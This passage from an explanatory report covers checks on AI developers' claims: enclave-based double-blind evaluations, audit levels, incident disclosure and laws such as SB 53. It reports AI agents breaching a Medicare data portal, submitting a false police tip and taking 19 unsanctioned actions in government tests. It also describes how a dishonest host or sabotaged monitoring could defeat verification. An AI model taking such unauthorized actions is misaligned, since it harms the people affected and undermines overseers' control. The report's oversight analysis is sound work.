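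In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic to try to solve this with an enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that used no secret material. The small, public GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the government's test. The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of machine time. People spent the rest agreeing on and approving the computation, even though everyone involved was on the same call.

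The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on harmful content specific to Singapore. The model ran in an enclave on Google Cloud, using a single Nvidia H100. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so they could see more than a score.

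Each side also had to be sure that the other's code would not leak its secrets. Normally both would read all the code, but a developer's code contains trade secrets. The designers therefore let each side black out parts of its code, and software checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Replacing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code that it could neither read nor check against the approved list. Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

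Google was therefore the developer, the host and part of the verification. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is probably true if Google was honest, and the enclave makes an accidental leak into training data much less likely. If Google had been determined to read the questions, it might have been able to do so through the unread code or the attestation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls the pilot the first in which two organizations used enclaves to protect assets that were actually confidential. That description is fair, but it does not claim that the pilot was secure against a dishonest host.

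The technical report gives no test scores, and the pilot was designed to keep secrets, not to show that the public gets the same Gemini that was tested. M's regulator would need the extra steps from the attested prototypes to show that. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as they were in 2024. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

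### Which audits could catch a lie

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 show roughly how far these arrangements go. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Could expose | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
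| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion, tampered chips |
| 4 | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

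Only the fourth level is meant to withstand a developer that uses every opportunity to cheat. Its auditors would take sample chips apart to look for tampering, pay whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing, and hire people to attack the verification system. The third level would catch most lies, but Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expected the company to exploit any opening would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

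METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to level two, at least for the one question it studied. The work lasted months and drew on interviews and internal data, but METR could not examine whatever it liked for years.

Brundage and colleagues thought level three might be possible in early 2027 and level four in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The second date looks optimistic, because nobody has yet built a full system for monitoring a data center from outside.

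### Incidents that the developer finds first

Even a good audit describes only the period it covers. After that, outsiders mostly rely on the developer to tell them what a model has done.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

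After a delay like this, the company may not have noticed the incident, or it may have noticed and taken its time. The victim can't easily tell which, because the company holds the agent's logs. The police did have their own record of the tip, which had reached their website, but the site had marked it as spam, and the police couldn't tell from a spam entry that an AI model wrote it.

When a government ran the agents, nobody had to wait for a developer to disclose what they did. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that AISI ran from July 25 to 28, using Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, and the news was public by August 5. But this is possible only for AISI's own tests, and the Claude model that wrote to the police was working for Anthropic.

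### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union now have rules for developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's code of practice describes how a developer can meet its duties under the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

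| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| False statements | Illegal if they concern catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | Illegal | Fines for misleading the European Commission when it formally asks for information |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
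| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used any | Optional | The code requires it, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle serious risks and requires an anonymous channel | No section of its own | The code forbids retaliation |

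The EU rules do the most to check a developer's claims. The Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and appoint independent experts to help. Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. M's developer might try to use either exception, but it would have to justify this to the Commission.

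*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check their claims. This checking is less developed. According to the report, California still needs more capacity for evaluating models, a way to ensure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. It also has to settle basic matters such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

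The incidents of 2026 illustrate the second need. SB 53 requires reports mainly when a model causes death or injury, when a catastrophic risk materializes, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The false police tip and the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. Even if the breach did, the report would go to officials in California, not Australia.

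SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version helps investigators more than ordinary readers, because it could later show what the company knew when it made a public statement.

### Why penalties deter lies better than mistakes

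To deter a lie, as with hidden computing, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the gain. Suppose that M's developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and could earn an extra $50 million by hiding a bad test result and launching M a month early. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $300 million, would if the chance of detection were better than one in six. The developer would also have to consider lawsuits and lost customers, which could easily cost it more than California's fine.

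Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection. To hide a failed test, the developer would probably need the silence of the people who ran it, their managers and whoever wrote the report. Any of them could go to the authorities, and protection from dismissal makes that less risky. That protection does little for outside evaluators, whom SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't cover.

None of this helps much if the developer believes its own false statement. Nobody inside the company knows the statement is false, so nobody can report it, and the company has no reason to fear a penalty for lying. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably cover a mistaken assurance like the one Anthropic might have given about Claude in August 2025.

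The law can prevent some errors by punishing carelessness. The Commission can fine a developer that negligently gives it incorrect information, which gives developers a reason to check their answers. Liability for the harm a model causes could have a similar effect, even when nobody has made a false statement. But a careful team can still underestimate M's hacking skill because it never thought of the right prompt. A second team with different ideas might find that prompt, so the code's requirement of outside evaluation is probably more useful than any fine for this kind of error.

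Penalties for false statements can also make companies vaguer. Anthropic's public statement about a factor of two matched its private central estimate but left out the uncertainty, so a prosecutor would have trouble calling it a lie. If the penalties had been much larger, a cautious lawyer might have advised the company to publish no figure, and METR would have had no public claim to compare with the private one.
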